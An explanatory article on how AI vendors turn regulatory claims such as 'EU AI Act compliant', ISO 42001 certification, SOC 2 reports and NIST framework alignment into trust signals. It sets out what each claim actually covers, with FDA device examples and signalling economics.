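# Compliance marketing: how AI vendors turn regulation into trust signals

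## What a compliance claim is and which AI rules it refers to

AI vendors often make compliance claims, which are public statements that a product or company meets, is ready for, or has a certain classification under a law or standard. Examples are "EU AI Act compliant", "ISO 42001 certified" and "not high-risk". Compliance marketing is the use of such claims to win customers, investors or goodwill. The claims work as trust signals, which buyers can see and take as evidence of a quality they cannot see. Vendors of business software mostly cite the EU AI Act, the standard ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 reports and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Developers of the largest models also cite a European Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law.

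Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells software that scores how well job applicants fit a vacancy. In a post on its website, *AI you can trust*, the company describes certificates such as the one for ISO 42001 as "verified proof of ethical AI" and says they guarantee data security and regulatory compliance.

That sentence is based on a real certificate. Eightfold (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's controls for risk management, data governance, human oversight, monitoring and incident response. The announcement ends with a caution, missing from the later post, that this "is not a product-level or model-specific certification". The certifier assessed the company's procedures, not whether its matching model scores applicants fairly.

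In a guide for personnel managers, Eightfold describes its system as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines the same way, since they treat tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as likely to be high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the Act obliges the provider of a hiring tool to assess the system itself. An ISO 42001 certificate will not fulfil that duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the standard helps a firm set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions "are not aligned with the quality management system" that the Act requires. Eightfold's certificate is genuine, but it cannot guarantee what the post promises, at least for the AI Act.

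The claims on other pages of the same website are more careful. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* describes only a "readiness program" for the AI Act and links to the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. Those audits cover the software's scores, so they come closer to what an applicant would want to know.

### Compliance, safety and kinds of proof

Compliance means that a product or firm meets the requirements of a particular rule. Lawmakers hope that compliance will make products safe, meaning unlikely to harm people in actual use, but a product can be either one without being the other.

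The word "compliant" means little until the vendor names the rule. Suppose a vendor begins selling a CV-screening tool in the EU in November 2027, and the tool wrongly marks down people who have taken career breaks. The AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply to such tools a month later, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts a type of system that is already on the market by then, as long as its design stays the same. The vendor may therefore keep selling new copies to private employers without a conformity assessment, and it breaks none of the Act's high-risk rules even though its tool harms applicants. The vendor might still be breaking equality or data protection law. A rival that enters the market in January 2028 with a tool that ranks the same applicants accurately would break the Act if it failed to draw up the technical documentation.

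Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets its legal requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in EU law, which also covers processes, services, systems, persons and bodies. In a self-assessment, the firm that sells the product judges whether it meets the requirements. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or management system meets a standard. Attestation, in the strict sense, is an accountant's opinion on a firm's own description of its controls.

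Other assessors have adopted the accountants' form. In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), the audit firm BABL AI gives an opinion on Eightfold's automated interviewer, based on an audit of Eightfold's "bias testing assertions" and supporting documents. Eightfold did the testing, and BABL AI checked whether the methods and evidence satisfied its criteria.

Vendors also mix up these terms. Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, announced an "ISO 42001 accreditation" and an attestation of alignment with the NIST framework, and called the two "these accreditations". But accreditation is the approval a national body gives to certifiers. Workday instead had a certificate from one assessor, Schellman, and an opinion from another, Coalfire.

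Every certificate and report has a scope: the products, sites, controls and dates it covers. Coalfire's *Certificate of Registration* (2023) for Eightfold, an information security certificate, covers only the management systems that support one platform's operations. Its terms require that advertisements referring to it "comply with the intention of the certificate". Workday publishes separate SOC 3 reports for its main enterprise products, its employee survey tool, its sourcing tool and its contract software, so the report on one does not cover the others.

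### The categories of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. It sorts AI systems by risk. The law firm CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025) guide sets out four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High risk: systems for such areas as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The Act's main product requirements attach here.
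- Limited risk: chatbots, for example, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and most video games, on which the Act places no special requirements.

Jacobs and colleagues describe two ways an AI system can become high-risk under the Act. The first applies to products regulated by the older laws listed in Annex I, and to their safety components, such as part of a medical device. An AI system of this kind is high-risk if those laws already require an outside assessment. The second applies to systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring. These systems are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished.

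The provider makes that last judgement. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and the authorities may ask to see it. "Not high-risk" is therefore often a self-assessment. The classification also depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies, including in its sales material. In July 2026 the European Union tied the definition of a safety component more closely to intended purpose. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose.

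Jacobs and colleagues object to the first route because it makes an AI system's category depend on how an older law ranks the product around it, which they argue gives too little weight to risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors and so has a stake in how much work those assessors get. Their description of the mechanism is still correct, because it follows from the wording of Article 6.

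### Who assesses a high-risk system

For most uses on the Annex III list, nobody outside the company has to examine a high-risk system before it reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of the list, which include education, employment and law enforcement, follow a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. The Commission can change this later if internal control proves ineffective.

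The rules are stricter for biometric systems, point 1 of the list. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match the law, or common specifications, which the Commission sets. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated, must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The harmonised standards are late, and if neither they nor common specifications exist when the duty begins, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

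AI in products such as medical devices and toys follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Where the product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues note that AI in vehicles is not currently assessed against the AI Act's requirements. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery into the same group as vehicles and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

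Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, stating that the system meets the requirements, and affixes the CE marking, the two letters also found on toys and chargers. No authority awards the marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. A hiring tool's marking will have no number, because only the provider has checked the system. An AI-based medical device may well carry a CE marking today, but that marking is based on medical-device law.

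### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. By then the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Union gave this as its reason for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. With its changes the calendar looks like this:

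| Obligation under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring; measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing chatbots and deepfakes and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
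| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 (before the Omnibus, 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk requirements for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (before the Omnibus, 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

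The delay applies to only some of the rules. The law firm Steptoe notes that the bans and the duties on general-purpose models continued without a break. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the extra four months for marking AI-generated content, which ended on 2 December 2026, did not apply to the other transparency duties.

A vendor of hiring software can therefore truthfully say in December 2026 that it complies with the AI Act, if it observes the bans and the transparency rules. It cannot mean that its product has met a legal duty to satisfy the high-risk requirements, because no such duty exists yet. Some vendors claim to be ready instead. In a 2026 post, Workday describes itself as "already operating to an EU AI Act-ready standard", and cites its ISO 42001 certificate, its alignment with the NIST framework and an internal process that maps its products to the Annex III list.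 The mapping is sensible preparation, but the EU has published no standard of readiness, so "ready" is Workday's own judgement.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and the Act regulates them separately from the systems that companies build on them. Model developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and limit severe risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

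Signing the code of practice carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised standard. A firm that applies such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the firm as meeting the matching legal requirement unless evidence shows otherwise. The European Union states in the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption. Developers may still rely on a code to show how they comply if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, and signing earns them some credit with regulators. A buyer should also ask which code a vendor has signed, because there is a second voluntary one, on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm Cobalt.

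### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the NIST framework

The other three references that vendors favour are not laws. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that lists what an organisation must do to set up, run and keep improving its AI governance. Certification auditors look for policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and evidence that staff follow them. A firm with a mediocre model can pass if it manages the model as the standard prescribes. The EU is preparing its own standard for the quality management system in the AI Act. The draft, *prEN 18286* (2025) from the European standards body CEN, includes an annex that maps it to ISO/IEC 42001.

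ISO management-system certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits. Openli's *Security information & certifications*, a listing of vendors' credentials, gives 16 November 2026 as the expiry date of a privacy certificate that Eightfold received on 16 November 2023. Anyone relying on that certificate after the expiry date has to check whether it has been renewed.

SOC 2 is a report that an independent accountant writes under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them against criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Customers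 normally receive the full report under a confidentiality agreement, while a SOC 3 report is a short version for the public. None of the criteria covers the accuracy or fairness of an AI model. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate because the accountant issues an opinion, which can contain exceptions, rather than a certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issues no certificate for it, but a vendor can pay an assessor to compare its practices with the framework and then announce the result, as Workday did with Coalfire. Dayforce (2026), another personnel-software company, announced a "NIST AI RMF attestation" beside its ISO 42001 certificate and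 described both as "independent validations". This wording suggests that the two credentials are of the same kind, but only ISO 42001 has a certification scheme.

| Reference | Who judges | Object of the judgement | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most Annex III uses (such as hiring) | The provider | The system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | Until a substantial modification |
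| AI Act, biometrics without full use of standards | A notified body | Quality management system and technical documentation | Up to four years; a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product law | The product, including its AI requirements | As the certificate or product law provides; a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
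| Code of Practice | Nobody certifies signatories; the Commission and the member states' AI Board monitor results | The developer's commitments on its models | While the developer remains a signatory |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The organisation's AI management system, within the scope | Normally three years, with yearly checks |
| SOC 2 | An independent accountant | The vendor's description of its controls, and the controls | No expiry date; it covers a past date or period, and buyers usually want a recent one |
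| NIST framework | The firm itself, or an assessor it hires | The firm's risk-management practices | No fixed term |

### Compliance marketing and AI washing

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product contains or what it can do with AI. The vendor Eightfold offers personnel managers a checklist for telling "AI-native platforms from AI-washed features", and on the same page presents its ISO 42001 certificate as a mark of responsible AI.

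The two practices can appear in a single advertisement, but a buyer has to check them differently. A buyer can test a vendor's claim that its screening tool predicts job performance by comparing the predictions with how the recruits perform. To check a claim that the vendor holds an ISO 42001 certificate, the buyer has to read the certificate, including its scope and date. That claim can be true even if the tool doesn't predict job performance.

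## How a legal category is turned into a sales claim

A compliance claim can mislead buyers even when it is based on something real, such as a certificate, a deadline or an exemption, if the vendor misdescribes it slightly. Seven forms of this recur in AI marketing.

### A firm's certificate presented as a product's

Perforce (2026), which sells tools for software developers, announced on 9 February 2026 that "several AI products and features within its portfolio obtained ISO 42001 certification". Products cannot obtain that certification. Later in the same sentence, Perforce correctly wrote that the standard validates how an organisation manages AI.

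This mistake is easy to make because a certificate's scope often names the products that the management system covers. A buyer can learn from the scope that the firm develops and runs those products under the procedures the auditor checked. Other vendors have shortened the claim further. OneAdvanced, a business software company, offers "certified AI solutions" based on its ISO 42001 certificate, and Faini, a technologist at Oracle, refers to Oracle's "certified AI services".

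Certifiers forbid clients to present a management system certificate as a product certificate. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* page tells clients that the mark "shall not be used on products", and DNV's *Use of certification marks* warns against any use suggesting that a product or service holds the certificate. Bureau Veritas may require an extra statement when a client shows the mark beside a product on a web page. The problem predates AI marketing. ISO (2003) was already asking firms with quality and environmental certificates to be precise about which activities and locations the certificates covered.

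A vendor can make its announcement accurate by adding only a sentence or two. CloudSEK, a security company, wrote that its ISO 42001 certification "is not a product add-on" and applies to its AI management system as a whole.

A vendor can also imply more than its certificate covers without mentioning products. TigerEye (2025), which sells AI for analysing business data, announced on 25 August 2025 that its certificate underscored its "commitment to safe, explainable, and transparent AI". A commitment is hard to disprove, but a reader may conclude that the AI is safe, which the certifier did not assess.

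### Self-assessment and registration presented as approval

The European AI Bureau is a private company, although its name resembles that of the European AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission. It sells a ten-minute self-assessment that tells clients their risk class, followed by an audit that it says "produces defensible proof of conformity". The company calls the package a path to certification. For most uses on the AI Act's Annex III list, however, providers assess their own systems and do not receive a certificate. A private audit may improve that assessment, but no authority has to accept it as proof.

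The Act requires outside assessment for some biometric systems. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first body to gain accreditation for such systems under the Act. A vendor of ordinary hiring software cannot get an AI Act certificate through that route, so "AI Act certified" on its website must refer to something else.

Registration is even further from approval. Providers will enter their own systems in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), they must also register systems that they have exempted from the high-risk category. A buyer therefore could not tell from the words "registered in the EU database" whether a tool was high-risk. In the US, under the rule in the Food and Drug Administration's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding*, a company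 misbrands a medical device if it uses its registration number to create an impression of official approval.

### Legal minimums presented as distinctions

*The 2026 “Audit-Ready” Deadline and AI Trust Marks for Partners*, by the training company AI CERTs, promotes marks that vendors can show to corporate buyers. To earn one, a vendor demonstrates that it documents its AI use, trains its staff, can handle an audit and has a process for incidents. The company warns that vendors without the marks face longer sales cycles or exclusion from regulated work.

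The AI Act's literacy duty already applies to providers and business users of AI, so a vendor that advertises staff training may be advertising something its EU rivals must do too. Eightfold's New York bias audits are also required by law. They are worth reading, but having them does not show that Eightfold is more careful than its competitors, unless many of them are ignoring the law.

### Readiness presented as compliance

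In its announcement *Leading the way in trustworthy AI Act ready solutions*, Intric, which supplies AI software to public authorities, promises "AI Act compliance built in and customers prepared from day one". These are two different claims, because customers can prepare now but cannot yet comply with high-risk duties that have not started.

Preparation is still useful because the obligations are coming. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main duties for high-risk systems as generally unchanged by the law that postponed them. Another problem with the words "built in" will remain after 2027, which is that the Act's duties depend on how an authority uses the software. A town council that uses an AI assistant to summarise its minutes has few duties under the Act. If it uses the same assistant to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits, that use falls in a high-risk area, and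 the supplier cannot have dealt with this in advance unless it designed and documented the product for that use.

### "Not high-risk" presented as "safe"

"Not high-risk" sounds like a judgement about danger, but under the AI Act it is mostly a judgement about whether a system's use is on a list. Even if the use is on the Annex III list, the provider can exempt the system by showing that it does one of the following:

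- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will do a job, cannot be exempted. The European Commission writes that an exempt system counts as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and that nobody separately assesses the danger.

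The Commission's hiring examples show that a system's legal category is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register is exempt because it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and passes problems to staff. It could still cost a qualified lawyer a job if it reported the wrong result and nobody followed up. Software that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the high-risk use altogether, even if its advice is bad.

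The Commission rejects another argument vendors may make, that a tool is not high-risk because a recruiter makes the final decision. In its example, recruiters can override a tool's ranking of applicants, but the tool is high-risk because they use its scores as a primary input. Authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

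### Alignment with a framework presented as certification

Dayforce announced a "NIST AI RMF attestation" alongside its ISO 42001 certificate. This is the clearest case of the conversion, because NIST sets no pass mark.

Some vendors advertise the total number of credentials they hold. Maven AGI (2026), which sells AI for customer service, announced on 18 February 2026 that an ISO 42001 certificate had expanded its portfolio to "nine independent certifications and attestations". The announcement distinguishes certifications from attestations, but the total counts them equally. A buyer cannot tell from the total how many of the credentials concern AI, or whether any of them cover the same controls. If a vendor also counts alignment with a framework, that alignment looks like another certificate.

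### A tool sold as making its buyer compliant

Faini writes that customers of Oracle's certified services "inherit key elements of the management system", such as methods for assessing risk and monitoring. This is partly true, because when a supplier runs a control, such as monitoring its own servers, the customer can rely on it instead of building another. But the customer cannot inherit the supplier's certificate or its compliance with the law.

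HaystackID's *The Gatekeeper's Key* points out that an employer using a vendor's platform to screen job applicants still has its own duties, even though it didn't build the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and tell applicants about its use. HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence for lawyers, advises buyers to check the vendor's conformity assessment, CE marking and registration first, and then to set up their own monitoring.

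### How sales copy helps to decide the legal category

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a provider specifies a system's intended purpose in its "promotional or sales materials" and statements, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. The sales page therefore has legal effect, because it helps to define the intended purpose, which helps to decide whether the system is high-risk. That category in turn determines which compliance claims the page can truthfully make.

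Some tools use a language model to extract facts from documents. A vendor that advertises such a tool for sorting the information in CVs into a searchable database can probably claim an exemption from the high-risk category, because the European Commission gives this use as an example of an exempt one. If the vendor adds that the tool "finds your five best candidates", the tool becomes high-risk, even if its code has not changed.

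A vendor might advertise to recruiters while excluding hiring in its terms of service. The European Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials.

*How AI should be used in radiology* examines 139 statements of intended use for commercial radiology software. Of these, 56 contained disclaimers, and 13 of those appeared to contradict the product's own claim. In six cases the manufacturer wrote "not for diagnostic use" about a product it offered as an aid to diagnosis, triage or risk scoring.

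If a provider presents an AI system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Under this reading, a system can be high-risk even if its provider never mentions a high-risk use.

Providers have grounds to dispute that reading. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The Commission itself accepts in a footnote that software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory be used to select a self-employed bidder. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. In *Classification of high risk AI systems*,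 the law firm PLMJ nevertheless expects supervisory authorities to take the guidelines into account. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

Some compliance claims are risky for the vendors who make them. A banner reading "AI Act compliant hiring" is evidence that the vendor intends its product for hiring, and therefore that the product is high-risk. A vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk category has to give up the customers that banner would attract.

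Narrow sales copy can also shift legal obligations to the buyer. Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If a vendor consistently describes its product as a writing assistant and excludes use in hiring, an employer that uses it to rank applicants may have to carry out the conformity assessment itself once the rules apply.

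American device law works similarly. In August 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter about a software-based health product after an inspection. According to AGG's *AI Claims*, a law firm's commentary on the letter, promotional claims define a product's intended use, and words such as "detect", "predict" or "screen" can bring software under device regulation even if the company did not intend it.

### FDA clearance and the marketing of medical devices

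Researchers have measured the gap between marketing and regulatory documents for AI medical devices in the United States. Most of these devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before it starts selling and must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This means that the two have the same intended use, and that any differences in technology raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness.

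Premarket approval is a stricter procedure, mainly for the highest-risk devices, and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that entered the market between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

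A manufacturer may call most AI devices "FDA-cleared" but not "FDA-approved". Under 21 CFR 807.97, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that cites the premarket notification procedure to create an impression of approval is misbranding its product.

Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for AI features that appear in a device's marketing but not in its clearance documents. They went through about 3,500 records of devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022 and removed devices with no retrievable summary or no significant software. They then compared the summaries of the remaining 119 devices with the manufacturers' marketing.

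| Category in the review | Clearance documents | Marketing | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent, with AI | Mention AI or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm | Matches | 44 | 37.0% |
| Adherent, without AI | No mention of AI | No mention of AI | 52 | 43.7% |
| Contentious | No mention of AI | Hints at AI with words such as "smart" | 8 | 6.7% |
| Discrepant | No mention of AI | States that the device uses AI, or uses AI-related terms | 15 | 12.6% |

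Overall, 80.7% of the devices were consistent. The 84% in the article's abstract is an adjusted score that counts each contentious device as half consistent. Excluding the 52 devices that mention AI in neither place raises the discrepant share to 22%, or 15 of the remaining 67. Another eight of the 67 were contentious.

One device whose marketing did not match its clearance was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. The manufacturer advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics". The clearance summary mentions an algorithm but does not discuss AI, and the device was not on the FDA's public list of AI devices. The advertisement may well be accurate, since summaries have no required format and one may leave out a feature that another describes. But a hospital cannot tell from the clearance whether the FDA examined the advertised AI.

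Clark and colleagues did not aim to show that the devices were unsafe, and they found marketing material for some devices almost impossible to obtain. Aphinyanaphongs was blunter, saying in an interview quoted in AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* that some AI companies "exaggerate what is approved".

The FDA sometimes acts against companies that do this. Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* describes Exer Labs, whose website offered an app to "screen and treat Parkinson's, TB, Cerebral Palsy and more". The FDA found that these claims went well beyond the app's 510(k) clearance and told the company to change its marketing or stop distributing the app until it had premarket approval.

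*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to 5 December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). This does not mean that the manufacturers broke any rule, because 510(k) clearance does not normally require a trial of patient outcomes. But a buyer who takes "FDA-cleared" to mean "shown to improve patients' health" is assuming evidence that almost none of these devices has.

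### A hiring tool's claims, line by line

In this invented example, set in December 2026, a company called Brightlane sells a tool that scores CVs and ranks applicants for private employers in the EU. Its product page includes four compliance claims.

| Claim on the page | What an employer may infer | What an employer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| "EU AI Act compliant" | Brightlane believes that it observes the rules now in force, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work. | That anyone has assessed the tool against the high-risk requirements, or that the employer will meet its own duties by using it. |
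| "ISO 42001 certified AI" | If the certificate is valid, an outside body has checked Brightlane's procedures for managing AI within the stated scope. | That the certifier tested the ranking model, or that the scope includes this tool. |
| "SOC 2 Type II" | An accountant has examined Brightlane's description of its controls and tested whether they worked over a past period. | That the accountant found no exceptions, or that the tool ranks applicants fairly. |
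| "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" | Brightlane, or an assessor it paid, has compared its practices with the framework. | That NIST has reviewed or endorsed the company, or that it passed a test. |

The employer can check most of these lines by asking for documents. The ISO certificate should name the certifier, the scope and the dates. The SOC 2 report should show which products and months the accountant examined, and any exceptions. For the NIST line, the employer can ask who made the comparison and whether it covered the ranking tool. The AI Act line is harder to check, because Brightlane does not yet have to produce a declaration of conformity. The employer can ask which articles the company means and whether it has prepared the technical documentation the Act will require.

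It is particularly easy to read too much into SOC 2. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026), an article about a compliance software company's advertising campaign, describes SOC 2 as a sign to buyers that a company "can be trusted with your data". That claim is broader than the accountant's opinion. Even a company that protects applicants' data perfectly may rank those applicants badly. To judge the rankings, the employer needs test results for the model, preferably on applicants and vacancies like its own.

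Suppose Brightlane adds the footnote "Not intended for employment decisions." Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the tool would still be high-risk, because the rest of the page offers it for ranking job applicants. The footnote would, however, give the employer a good reason to ask Brightlane what the tool is intended for.

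## When a compliance claim tells the buyer something

An employer that asks Brightlane for its certificate, SOC 2 report and test results spends staff time learning what the vendor already knows, such as how often its tool ranks applicants wrongly. Economists have studied this problem of hidden quality since the 1970s, and their models show when a badge on a product page can reduce it.

### How hidden quality spoils a market

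*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. Owners know whether their cars are sound and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which makes the average car on sale worse.

In his numerical version, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. Buyers value that car at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

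A vendor that has spent heavily on testing its hiring tool for bias has the same problem as the owner of a good used car, because it cannot recover the cost if buyers cannot see the difference. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A compliance badge could be another if buyers have good reason to believe it. Employers need such a signal more than car buyers do. A car's owner soon notices a bad engine, but an employer may never discover that a tool rejected its best applicants, since it does not see how they would have performed.

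### Why the cost of a badge matters

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a seller can prove hidden quality by doing something costly. In his example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers would end up with only 0.5 if they studied, so they don't. Stronger workers end up with 1.25 by studying, so they do, and employers can tell the two groups apart.

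The qualification works as a signal because it costs weaker workers more. Spence also describes a market in which everybody buys the qualification and employers learn nothing from it. If half the workers are strong and half are weak, and the qualification costs everyone 0.4, they will all buy it to avoid looking weak. A cheap AI badge could spread the same way, with each vendor paying for one because its rivals have.

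A signal of one ability may also not be evidence of another. An ISO 42001 certificate probably costs less for a company whose procedures are already in order, but there is no obvious reason it should cost less for a company whose model ranks applicants accurately.

Imitation can become easier over time. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can use AI to improve their cover letters. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, and in some outcomes weaker and stronger applicants send the same letter. Evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, restores some of the difference. Weak vendors can likewise use a language model to draft the policies and risk assessments that an auditor reads, but they will find it harder to fake the results of a test that the buyer runs.

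### When a bad vendor makes a false claim

Spence's workers could not lie about their education, but vendors can make false claims. A bad vendor gains from claiming to be good whenever

B − c − pF > 0

where B is the value of being believed, c the cost of the badge, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty. Suppose that B is 200,000 euros, c is 20,000 and F is 1,000,000.

| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Bad vendor's gain from the claim |
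|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 170,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 18% | 180,000 | 0 |

A good vendor risks no penalty and always gains 180,000 by making the claim. At a 1% chance of being caught, bad vendors make it too, and they stop only when the chance reaches 18%. If the chance stayed at 1%, the penalty would have to rise to 18 million to have the same effect.

Outside verification can also stop bad vendors from making the claim. If an auditor refused to certify a bad vendor until it had spent 200,000 on better procedures, the vendor would either give up or improve. An auditor that charges every vendor 20,000 and passes them all doesn't help buyers tell good vendors from bad ones.

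The value of being believed also depends on how many vendors lie. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) models a firm that knows its own quality and faces an expected penalty for overstating it. When the penalty is low, a bad firm always lies and buyers ignore the claim. When it is high, nobody lies. In between, a bad firm sometimes lies, and buyers rationally believe the claim in part, even when it is false. Tougher penalties in this middle range make false claims rarer but more convincing, and they raise good firms' profits because buyers believe their claims more readily.

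Rhodes and Wilson also conclude that buyers can gain from a little false advertising, because their distrust stops a monopolist from charging so much. When a product can do serious harm, though, eliminating false claims is usually best for buyers. *Regulating Product Communication*, which models competing firms, concludes that low fines are always worse than none and that high fines help only if honest disclosure is fairly cheap. A small AI vendor with a good product may be unable to afford the audit that would prove its quality.

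### Reputation as a penalty

A seller can also lose its reputation, which acts as a penalty even without a regulator. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers graded the card themselves, at no cost, in 33% of listings and used a paid outside grader in 4%. A better reputation was associated with a higher price, relative to the market, for cards that sellers had graded themselves but not for cards with an outside grade. Sellers were also more likely to use an outside grader for more valuable cards.

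In their model, sellers grade honestly as long as the damage to their reputation would outweigh the profit from lying. Sellers with a lot of reputation to lose can therefore make believable claims about fairly valuable cards, but above some value buyers need an outside grader. The listings fit this pattern, but they do not prove that reputation causes the higher prices.

A vendor that writes "EU AI Act compliant" on its own website is grading itself. Reputation probably protects readers of that claim less well than it protects card collectors, who can inspect a card when it arrives and leave bad feedback. An employer can't complain about a tool's mistakes if it never learns of them.

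### What a buyer should conclude from a badge

Suppose 600 of 1,000 vendors are good and 400 are bad. If 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones have a badge, then 570 good and 320 bad vendors display it. A buyer who picks a vendor with the badge has a 570 in 890 chance of getting a good one, or about 64%, compared with 60% for a buyer who picks at random from all 1,000.

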